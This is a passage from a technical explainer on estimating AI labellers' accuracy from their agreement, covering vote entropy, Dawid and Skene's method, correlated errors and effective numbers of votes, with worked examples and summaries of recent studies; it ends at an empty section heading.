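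agreement = 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + 2*B*

Under independence, *B* is just *p*₁*p*₂. Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations with three unknown error rates.

Suppose half of the comments are complaints and each model is equally likely to err in either direction. Models A and B agree on 74% of the comments, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the errors are independent, each result is the product of the two models' scores, where a model's score is twice its accuracy minus 1. Model A's score is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

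Models with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because reversing every vote doesn't change which models agree. Using the method therefore requires assuming that the models do better than chance, which is usually safe.

The independence assumption is much less safe. Suppose the three models keep these accuracies on 90% of the comments, but all of them are wrong on the other 10%. The agreement figures rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the calculation now gives accuracies of about 90%, 83% and 74%, although the true accuracies have dropped to 81%, 72% and 63%. The estimates are too high because the method in effect counts the shared errors as correct answers. Agreement would be exactly the same if all three models were right on those 10%, but the true accuracies would then be 91%, 82% and 73%.

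Platanios and colleagues tested the calculation on three simple classifiers from a system that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "beverage". The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the range the method allows. The system's designers had tried to make its classifiers err independently, but pairs were still wrong together roughly eight or nine times as often as independence would predict.

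Without the independence assumption, there are too few equations to determine the error rates. Agreement among *N* models gives 2ᴺ − *N* − 1 equations, one for each group of two or more models. There are 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns, one error rate for each model and one joint error rate for each group. Five models, for example, give 26 equations and 31 unknowns. The unknowns always outnumber the equations by *N*, so adding models doesn't help. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution, out of infinitely many, in which errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

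That worked well on the noun phrases, where the estimates' average error fell to about half a percentage point with four classifiers. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 with eight. The method would not help with the three bus models, because independent errors at rates of 10%, 17% and 26% reproduce all of their agreement figures exactly. It would again give accuracies of 90%, 83% and 74%.

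### Dawid and Skene's model

The most widely used method of this kind comes from work on medical records. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model allows any number of labels and gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how likely it is to assign each label for each possible true label. For example, one model might call 20% of neutral comments negative but hardly ever call a negative comment neutral. The method also estimates how common each true label is.

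The difficulty is circular. The true labels would be easy to infer if the labellers' error rates were known, and the error rates would be easy to count if the true labels were known. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems:

1. In the expectation step, the algorithm takes the current error rates as correct and calculates, for each item, the probability of each possible true label. It multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability that each labeller would have voted as it did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
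2. In the maximisation step, it takes those probabilities as correct and recounts every labeller's errors. A comment that is 84% likely to be a complaint counts as 0.84 of a complaint and 0.16 of a non-complaint. The algorithm updates the label frequencies in the same way.

It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop improving the fit to the votes. Dawid and Skene describe this as slow but sure.

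The resulting probabilities can differ between 2–1 splits, even though all such splits have the same vote entropy. Take models A, B and C with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and independent errors. If A and B outvote C, the majority label is right 94% of the time. If A and C outvote B, it is right 84% of the time. If B and C outvote A, it is right only 51% of the time, because A's vote is almost as strong as evidence as the other two combined. A researcher with limited time for rereading should start with the comments on which A disagrees with both B and C.

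*Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI models that labelled pictures and videos, and found it more accurate than majority voting on all four datasets tested. The smallest gain was on videos of human actions, from 92.4% to 93.8%, and the largest was on photographs of food, from 76.9% to 82.7%. On bird photographs the method was 91.5% accurate, against 85.8% for majority voting. That test suited the method, which is best at learning to discount a weak labeller, because one of the four labellers was an artificial one that the researchers had set to be right 60% of the time.

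It still assumes that labellers err independently once the true label is fixed, so it fails in the same way as the simpler calculation on the comments that mislead all three bus models. It would report that a unanimous label is 99% likely to be correct, when the true figure is 81%. With three models and two labels, the fitted model matches the votes perfectly, so checking its fit would not expose the problem. With five models, the researcher might notice more unanimous votes than independence predicts, but a batch of very easy comments would produce the same surplus.

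### Errors common to the whole panel

Votes can reveal some dependence between models. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) studies panels in which some members copy the same hidden source with small variations. A strong correlation between two classifiers' votes suggests that both are accurate if they are independent, but this inference fails if they share a source. In an independent panel, each member can be assigned a number so that the covariance between any two members is the product of their numbers. Classifiers that share a source depart from this pattern, and the method groups them together. On data from a competition to detect mutations in DNA, the groups it found without labels resembled the dependence measured using the true labels.

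A bus researcher could use this to discover that two of five models behave almost like one, because those two can be compared with others that do not share their source. That comparison is impossible if all five models depend on the same source. Jaffe and colleagues note that when there is only one hidden source and it equals the true label, their model reduces to Dawid and Skene's. Votes scattered independently around a single shared misreading therefore cannot be distinguished from votes scattered independently around the truth. If all five models have learned to label sarcastic praise as praise, the accuracy estimates from Dawid and Skene's method will measure how faithfully each model applies that reading.

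Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar limit for models that give numerical scores. They write each score as the item's true quality plus the model's error. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose five models rate the severity of each complaint from 0 to 10, and all of them rate sarcastic complaints two points too low. Five accurate models would give the same scores if the sarcastic complaints really were two points milder, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

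Their analysis also shows that if each model's error consists of a part shared by all the models and an independent part, disagreement between the models depends only on the independent part. Averaging more models shrinks that part but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average may therefore be fairly accurate even when the models disagree widely, or bad when they agree closely.

Telling whether a panel's agreement reflects a correct label or a shared error requires evidence beyond the panel's votes. A common choice of reference is a stronger model, but Afrin and Shihab show that if the reference makes random errors, every model in the panel appears to deviate from the truth by the same amount on the same item, so the reference's mistakes look like a shared error of the panel. They suggest using two references that err for different reasons, such as an exact automatic check and a separate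 model. Asking the panel additional questions can also help. Gorbett and colleagues obtain a lower limit on shared error by checking whether two models both accept contradictory claims.

### Predicting how often a panel is unanimously wrong

If some gold labels are available, a researcher can measure how the models err and predict how often the whole panel will agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) proposes a formula for this prediction and tests it on question-answering benchmarks, where several models answer each question and the most common answer is selected.

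In Liu's model, every problem has its own difficulty, which is the probability that a model gets it right. These probabilities average *a*, the mean accuracy of the panel, and they vary just enough between problems to produce the error correlation ρ. Problems with a probability near 1 are the easy items, and those with a probability near 0 mislead almost every model. When a model is wrong, it gives a particular tempting wrong answer with probability *s*, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. The chance that all *M* models agree on the wrong answer is

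*s*ᴹ × ∏ [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*)

where *k* = 1/ρ − 1 and the product runs over *j* from 0 to *M* − 1. The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and *s*ᴹ is the probability that they all fall for the same wrong answer.

For three models with *a* = 0.8, ρ = 0.4 and *s* = 0.6, *k* is 1.5 and the product is (0.3 / 1.5) × (1.3 / 2.5) × (2.3 / 3.5), or 0.068. Multiplying by 0.6³ (0.216) gives about 0.015, so the panel will be unanimously wrong on about 1.5% of all items. With independent errors, the figure would be under 0.2%.

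Agreement is often weaker evidence in labelling tasks than in this example, because there are few wrong answers to choose from. With two labels, *s* has to be 1, and the same three models would be unanimously wrong on 6.8% of items and unanimously right on about 64%, so nearly 10% of their unanimous labels would be wrong. Adding two more models of the same kind would lower this error rate only to about 6%, whereas five independent models would have a rate of 0.1%.

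Liu measured these quantities for four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two years of the AIME, an American contest), graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge with ten answer options (MMLU-Pro). The last column shows the share of unanimous answers that were wrong.

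| Benchmark | Consensus correct | Panel unanimous | Unanimous and wrong | Predicted | Unanimous error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
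| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 29.8% |

Liu concludes that shared errors are close to zero on competition mathematics and more frequent on science and general knowledge. Most of the results fit this pattern, because a wrong numerical answer can take almost any value and so wrong answers rarely coincide. However, OlympiadBench has a higher rate of unanimous errors than GPQA. The AIME results show no unanimous errors, but the models agreed unanimously on only 16 of 60 problems, so the true error rate among unanimous answers could be as high as 17%.

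The 3% figure for GPQA is low because the panel was unanimous on only 26 questions. Anyone using agreement to decide which labels to accept needs the error rate among those unanimous answers, which is 6 out of 26, or about 23%.

The predictions in the table come from a longer version of the formula, in which Liu replaced the single *s* with the measured shares of up to six common wrong answers. He made the change because the simple version predicted that 41% of the answers on MMLU-Pro would be unanimously wrong, nearly three times the measured rate. The longer version reduced the average prediction error across the seven benchmarks from 4.6 percentage points to 0.9. Labelling tasks resemble multiple-choice questions more than free-form mathematics, so a researcher who tries the formula on labels should use the longer version.

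### Low scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro

A consensus accuracy of 37% on GPQA is surprisingly low. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, and models of this generation normally score far higher than the consensus did. The decoding settings are unlikely to be the cause. Each panel member gave one answer with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text. Liu used a temperature of 0.8 only for repeated samples from one model.

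The grading is a more likely cause. According to Liu, the grader compared the letters of multiple-choice answers, but the six unanimous errors the paper describes are written-out answers, such as pH values and amounts of energy. In two of the six, the panel was right and the grader rejected the wording. Correcting these lowers the share of unanimous errors from 3% to 2%. In a third, all four models answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, and the gold answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Liu counts this as a genuine shared error but also describes the gold answer as the same quantity in another unit. A panel choosing among four options would probably have got this question right.

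MMLU-Pro may have the same problem. When Liu drew twelve answers to each question from a single strong model, at least one was marked correct on only 48.9% of the questions. The model scores well on harder material, so this suggests that the grader rejected correct answers or that the prompt left something out. Liu attributes the 14.3% rate of unanimous errors to the ten-option format, which he says forces wrong answers to coincide. But four options should make them coincide even more often, so GPQA's rate should also have been high if the models had really chosen letters. The 14.3% may therefore include many correct answers.

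The mathematics results are more trustworthy because software can check whether two expressions are equal. For GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the study shows that the formula can reproduce how often a panel unanimously contradicts an answer key, but it is less certain how often the panel was actually wrong.

### Different models compared with repeated samples

Liu also compared the panel with repeated samples from one model. On AIME 2024, a vote among 32 samples from one model was right on 43.3% of the problems, while a vote among the four models, with one answer each, was right on 70.0%. Most of the benefit of resampling came from about the first eight samples. The panel appears to have done better because errors were less correlated between models than between samples from one model. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between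 models from different families.

A panel of different models could outperform a single model just because it includes better models. Liu controlled for this by resampling each of the four models in turn and averaging the results, so that the panel and the resampled models had the same mean accuracy. Using different models still gave a gain of 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 16.7 points is five problems. The experiment supports using different models, but the size of the benefit on other tasks is uncertain.

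In one of Liu's results, on AIME 2024, agreement among repeated samples separated correct consensus answers from wrong ones better than agreement among different models did. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.10 to 0.13 higher. The panel that produced the best answers was therefore not the one whose disagreement best located the errors. Locating errors matters more to someone who wants to use vote entropy to find wrong labels, but 30 problems are too few to settle which kind of agreement does it better.

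### The gold labels that the formula needs

A panel can vote without gold labels, but Liu's formula needs them to measure accuracy, error correlation and the share of wrong answers that coincide. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough. The 90% interval for the predicted consensus accuracy was about ±1.4 percentage points with 500 problems and ±5 points with 198. The predictions were about as good when they used the average pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks instead of the benchmark's own, so *a* and ρ are the quantities that most need labels from the task at hand.

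The bus researcher could label 300 comments by hand and apply the formula, but could also use those labels to count directly how many unanimous votes are wrong. The count requires no assumptions about how difficulty varies or how wrong answers cluster. The formula is more useful for questions the count can't answer, such as whether paying for two more models would reduce the errors on which all the models agree.

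## How well vote entropy finds wrong labels in practice

Researchers can test vote entropy on items that already have gold labels. After a panel of models labels the items, the researchers sort them by entropy and use the gold labels to check whether the errors are concentrated among the items on which the models disagreed.

### Scoring a warning signal

Suppose the bus panel is unanimous on 900 comments and gets 27 of them wrong. It splits on the other 100 and gets 33 wrong. The error rate on the unanimous comments is 3%, half the 6% rate for the whole dataset. Rereading only the split comments, a tenth of the dataset, would find 33 of the 60 errors, or 55%.

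A *risk–coverage curve* shows this trade-off for every possible cut-off. The researcher accepts the least disputed items first and gradually adds more disputed ones. At each step, they record the share of items accepted (the coverage) and the error rate among them (the risk). The error rate starts low and rises if entropy is useful, but stays roughly flat if it is not.

Many studies instead report a single number, such as the correlation between entropy and correctness or the AUROC. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. In the bus example, if all split comments count as equally disputed, the correlation is −0.38 and the AUROC is 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Although the correlation looks weak, using entropy would save the researcher a lot of reading.

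A different kind of score, which Zhou and Lin (2026) call the false-consensus lift in *JuryProbe*, divides the rate at which all the models in a panel accept a false claim by the rate that independent errors would produce. They measured it for three small, older models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) on factual claims that they had falsified by changing a number or a name. The lift was 3.1 for changed numbers and 18.1 for changed names.

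The two lifts are hard to compare, because the highest possible lift depends on how often each model errs. With three models, the lift can't exceed 4 if each misses half of the false claims, but it can reach 100 if each misses a tenth. The average error correlation between the models was in fact slightly lower for names (0.37) than for numbers (0.40). A high lift is good evidence that the models' errors aren't independent, but a researcher needs the unanimous error rate to know how many wrong labels will go undetected.

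### Nine models and about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a panel's votes. The panel had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are old by late 2026 standards.

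The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels per item. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the labeller reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the labeller chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two events. Kohli used the most common human label as the gold label. Many items are contested. In MNLI, at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 items.

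On MNLI, the consensus label was correct for 72.0% of items. It was correct for 90.9% of the 319 items on which the panel was unanimous and 63.1% of the 681 on which it split. The table builds a risk–coverage curve from Kohli's accuracy figures for each level of entropy. The last two columns in each row give the results of accepting every item in that row and the rows above it.

| Split of nine votes | Entropy (bits) | Items | Consensus correct | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
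|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 0 | 319 | 90.9% | 32% | 9.1% |
| 8–1 | 0.50 | 178 | 78.7% | 50% | 13.5% |
| 7–2 | 0.76 | 132 | 62.9% | 63% | 18.4% |
| 6–3 | 0.92 | 144 | 64.6% | 77% | 21.6% |
| 7–1–1 | 0.99 | 27 | 74.1% | 80% | 21.8% |
| 5–4 | 0.99 | 116 | 46.6% | 92% | 25.8% |
| More divided | 1.22 or more | 84 | 47.6% | 100% | 28.0% |

Vote entropy finds wrong labels better than random selection does. Someone who rereads the 200 most disputed items will find 106 of the 280 errors, while 200 items picked at random would contain about 56. But 22% of the 800 labels they accept without rereading will still be wrong. Even if they accept only unanimous labels and reread the other 681 items, 9% of the labels they accept will be wrong.

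The correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.34, and the counts in the table give an AUROC of 0.72. Both are close to the figures for the invented bus data, where rereading a tenth of the comments found more than half the errors. On MNLI, rereading a tenth of the items would find only about a fifth of the errors, because the models disagree on so many items that disagreement is only weak evidence of an error. A correlation or an AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much reading a researcher will save.

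Two rows also show that entropy doesn't capture the winning margin. A 7–1–1 split and a 5–4 split have almost the same entropy, but the consensus label was right for 74% of items with the 7–1–1 split and 47% of items with the 5–4 split. Only 27 items had a 7–1–1 split, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The panel's entropy also correlated weakly with the entropy of the 100 human labels (rank correlation 0.30). Many items that divided the models did not especially divide people, and vice versa.

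### The effective number of votes

Kohli summarises the overlap in the models' errors as an *effective number of votes*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

where *n* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it adjusts for people in the same household or neighbourhood giving similar answers. If *n* errors have equal variance and correlation φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)φ) / *n* times the variance of one error. The average of *m* independent errors has 1/*m* times that variance. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

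On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five models gave 1.96 on average, and the other four added only 0.22. If φ stayed the same, adding more models could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models were equivalent to 2.35 independent votes on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. Sets of ten human labels, drawn at random from each item's 100, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

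Kohli also simulated a panel whose models made errors independently but kept their real error patterns, estimated separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulated panel would have been right on 94.0% of MNLI items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. About 0.02% of its unanimous labels would have been wrong, compared with 9.1% of the real panel's.

All nine models in the panel were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong label to 29 of these items and split their votes between the two wrong labels on the other 22, so entropy could flag only those 22. About half of the 51 errors were items that the models wrongly called contradictions, although only 16.5% of the gold labels were contradictions. Some of these errors are debatable, since on average 35% of the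 human annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

The simulation probably overstates the role of shared mistakes, because it uses only three levels of difficulty. If some items within a level are harder for every model, the simulation counts the resulting overlap as correlation that difficulty can't explain. Using ten levels instead of three raised the share of the gap that difficulty explained on MNLI, but only from 6.8% to 13.5%. The cause hardly matters to a researcher looking for wrong labels, because entropy misses these errors either way.

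The effective number of votes is an average over all items. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that such an average can miss a benefit concentrated in a small group of items. For example, an extra source of evidence that helps only on 5–4 splits could correct many labels but barely change the average correlation.

Voting can help even when many voters are worth only a few votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping. Together they were worth only about 2.6 votes, but they did better than any one of them alone.

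### Prompts, model families and weighted votes

Kohli tried several ways to make the models' errors less alike. Rewording the MNLI prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.17 votes. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks the models to reason step by step before answering, reduced that value to 1.94 votes and lowered the consensus accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the models reasoned in similar ways and so reinforced their shared errors, but did not test this explanation separately.

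Choosing models from different developers helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes, while the average seven-model panel was worth 2.09. Kohli's explanation is that the best models tend to fail on the same hard items.

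Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Its within-family pairs include judges that differ in their prompts, which may explain the larger gap.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a model reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one. The table compares the accuracy of several ways of combining the votes.

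| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote with independent errors (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

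Dawid and Skene's method made the MNLI labels slightly worse. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy made almost no difference, even though that accuracy was measured with gold labels. Both methods help mainly by giving weak voters less weight, and these nine models had similar accuracy on MNLI, between 64% and 72%.

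The best single model beat the majority vote on three of the four tasks, but a researcher without gold labels wouldn't know which model that was. On MNLI, the average model was right on 67.5% of items, so the vote was still 4.5 points better than picking a model at random.

Agreement over each whole dataset would not have shown which tasks had more accurate consensus labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 on both MNLI and SNLI and 0.58 on AlphaNLI, while the accuracy of the consensus labels rose from 72% to 89% across the three tasks.

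### Panels with newer models

Newer models might make fewer shared errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested this on 1,000 items from each of the same three ChaosNLI datasets. The 32 models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, along with some from 2025.

By Kohli's formula, the 32 models were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly less than Kohli's nine models were worth. All 32 were wrong on 38 items in MNLI, 8 in SNLI and 4 in AlphaNLI. The majority vote was right on 68.6% of items in MNLI, 86.5% in SNLI and 93.0% in AlphaNLI, and beat the best single model only on SNLI. Li and colleagues also ran a different set of 32 models on 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, and that panel was worth 1.68 votes. This task is closer to the bus researcher's than labeling sentence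 pairs is, because the models label real comments by their tone.

The average model in the new MNLI panel labeled 66.0% of items correctly, no better than the average model in Kohli's panel. A likely reason is that people disagree over the gold labels. A model can get much better at language without getting better at predicting which of two defensible labels most annotators preferred.

The study therefore also measured how far the split of the models' votes on each item was from the split of the 100 human labels. The 32 models together came about as close as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Even an unlimited number of similar models would match only about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

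Choosing the panel's members carefully helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with weaker models whose errors overlapped less with the others'. The replacements that most increased the variety of errors also raised the vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But they needed gold labels to choose the replacements, and they evaluated the new panels on the same items they had used to choose the models.

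The pattern is similar when models grade answers against a list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that no combination of models reliably beat its best member on any of seven test sets. The study also examined 83 cases in which Jev, a cheaper grading model, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer.

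Even in a panel of three, the majority vote rarely beats the best model. Kim (2026) tested every combination of three models from large pools in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*. The vote beat the best of the three in 9.95% of combinations on general knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro), 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents (MuSiQue). In every combination, at least one of the other two models correctly answered some question that the best one got wrong, but the vote usually still did not beat the best model.

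### Error overlap in larger sets of models

The largest study of overlapping errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covers over 350 models, most of them now old. It uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM with 71 models and one run by Hugging Face with 349. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

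On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

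More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. In their regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 percentage points.

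Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. As models improve, questions with a wrong or disputed key make up more of their remaining errors, and good models would tend to agree on a better answer than the key's. Even so, replacing weak models in a panel with strong ones may make wrong labels harder to find through disagreement, though there should be fewer of them.

The study found a similar overlap when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The errors of a typical pair of models, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. Mistaken human ratings may have raised this correlation, since each one makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

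In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models included recent ones from 2026, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and much older ones, such as a version of Command R from August 2024. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because the overlap on those is automatically 100%.

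The majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or access to legal sources would help more than a consensus would.

Disagreement flagged errors better than the 87% suggests. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at most 5 of 100 unanimous answers were wrong. The majority vote got about 48 questions wrong, so at least 43 of its errors were on questions where the models disagreed. But the models disagreed on about two-thirds of the questions, so finding those errors would require checking about 205 answers. Kohli's MNLI results are very similar, with a third of items unanimous and 90% of the errors among the rest.

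Of the five questions that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. Unanimous wrong answers may therefore indicate a bad question as well as a gap in the models' knowledge.

### Agreement among repeated samples of one model

Ding tested how well a single model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. The test used 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected. The participants asked each question 50 times, using science questions from GPQA, which have four options each, and mathematics problems from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common one.

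Higher agreement was associated with correct majority answers in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The lowest correlation was for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, on GPQA. Each entry was one participant's set of 50 answers to a question, and in 77% of GPT-4.1's GPQA entries, at least 80% of the answers agreed. Keeping only these high-agreement entries reduced the share with a wrong majority answer only slightly, from 52% to 48%.

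Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On the same questions, its error rate was 48% overall and 36% among high-agreement entries. In a separate comparison using chain-of-thought prompts, the rates were 42% and 28%. When a model nearly always repeats its answer, agreement gives little information about which answers to doubt.

Some of the repetition came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, and the model chose the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions. The sample is small, but researchers who repeat a prompt may want to reorder the labels between runs so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement.

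Ding repeated the GPQA test on three Claude models from a later generation, with ten answers per question. Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at high agreement was 20%. These results may not reflect normal use, since Opus 4.7 was right on 58% of the questions, much lower than models of its generation usually score on GPQA.

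The check also compared models from different developers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain options would predict. Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1's wrong option on 10 of 14 questions. Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be due to chance. Adding a second developer's model would therefore have left many of GPT-4.1's confident errors in place.

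In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to investigate why wrong answers agree. For each question, they estimated which wrong answers the model preferred, using only the other participants' runs. They then simulated independent answers with those preferences. In runs with a wrong majority, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. When they repeated the experiment with five newer open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

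If a model consistently favors one wrong answer to a question, asking it more often makes the wrong majority more certain. Adding models has a similar effect on comments that most of them misread.

Comparing models can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses, but it doesn't always work better. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to its wording. On the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, this gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. In Liu's small AIME test, repeated sampling did better.

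### Open answers and short label lists

Much of the variation between tasks comes from how many different wrong answers are possible. If two models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. With two labels, their wrong answers always match, so 5.9% of the labels they agree on are wrong. With four labels and wrong answers chosen at random, the figure falls to 2.0%. If the answer can be any number or phrase, two wrong answers will rarely match and the figure approaches zero.

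Models' wrong answers match more often than they would by chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Questions have four options on Helm and mostly ten on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the chance rate of matching errors is less than half as high on the latter, but the measured rate is only down from 60% to 42%. The two leaderboards tested different models, so the number of options may not account for the whole difference.

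The results from mathematics fit the same explanation. In Ding's audit, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers to a contest problem were often scattered over many numbers, which lowered agreement and exposed the error, whereas a four-option question has only three possible wrong answers.

Many labelling tasks have only two or three labels. A third label helps somewhat, because models that are all wrong can still disagree. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, which raised the entropy. On a two-label task such as AlphaNLI, models that are all wrong must choose the same label, so the entropy is zero.

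The bus researcher could therefore ask for more detail than the final analysis needs. If the models must label each complaint by topic, such as fares, delays or staff, those that misread a comment may choose different topics and reveal a problem that would be missed if they all answered "negative". Finer labels also produce more disagreement on comments whose overall label is correct, so the researcher would have to check on a sample whether the extra disagreements reveal enough errors to justify reading those comments.

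## Agreement and entropy compared across easy and difficult tasks

The AI-CROWD protocol of de-Marcos and colleagues combines agreement, alignment with consensus and entropy to check whether a panel of models can do a task at all.

### The protocol step by step

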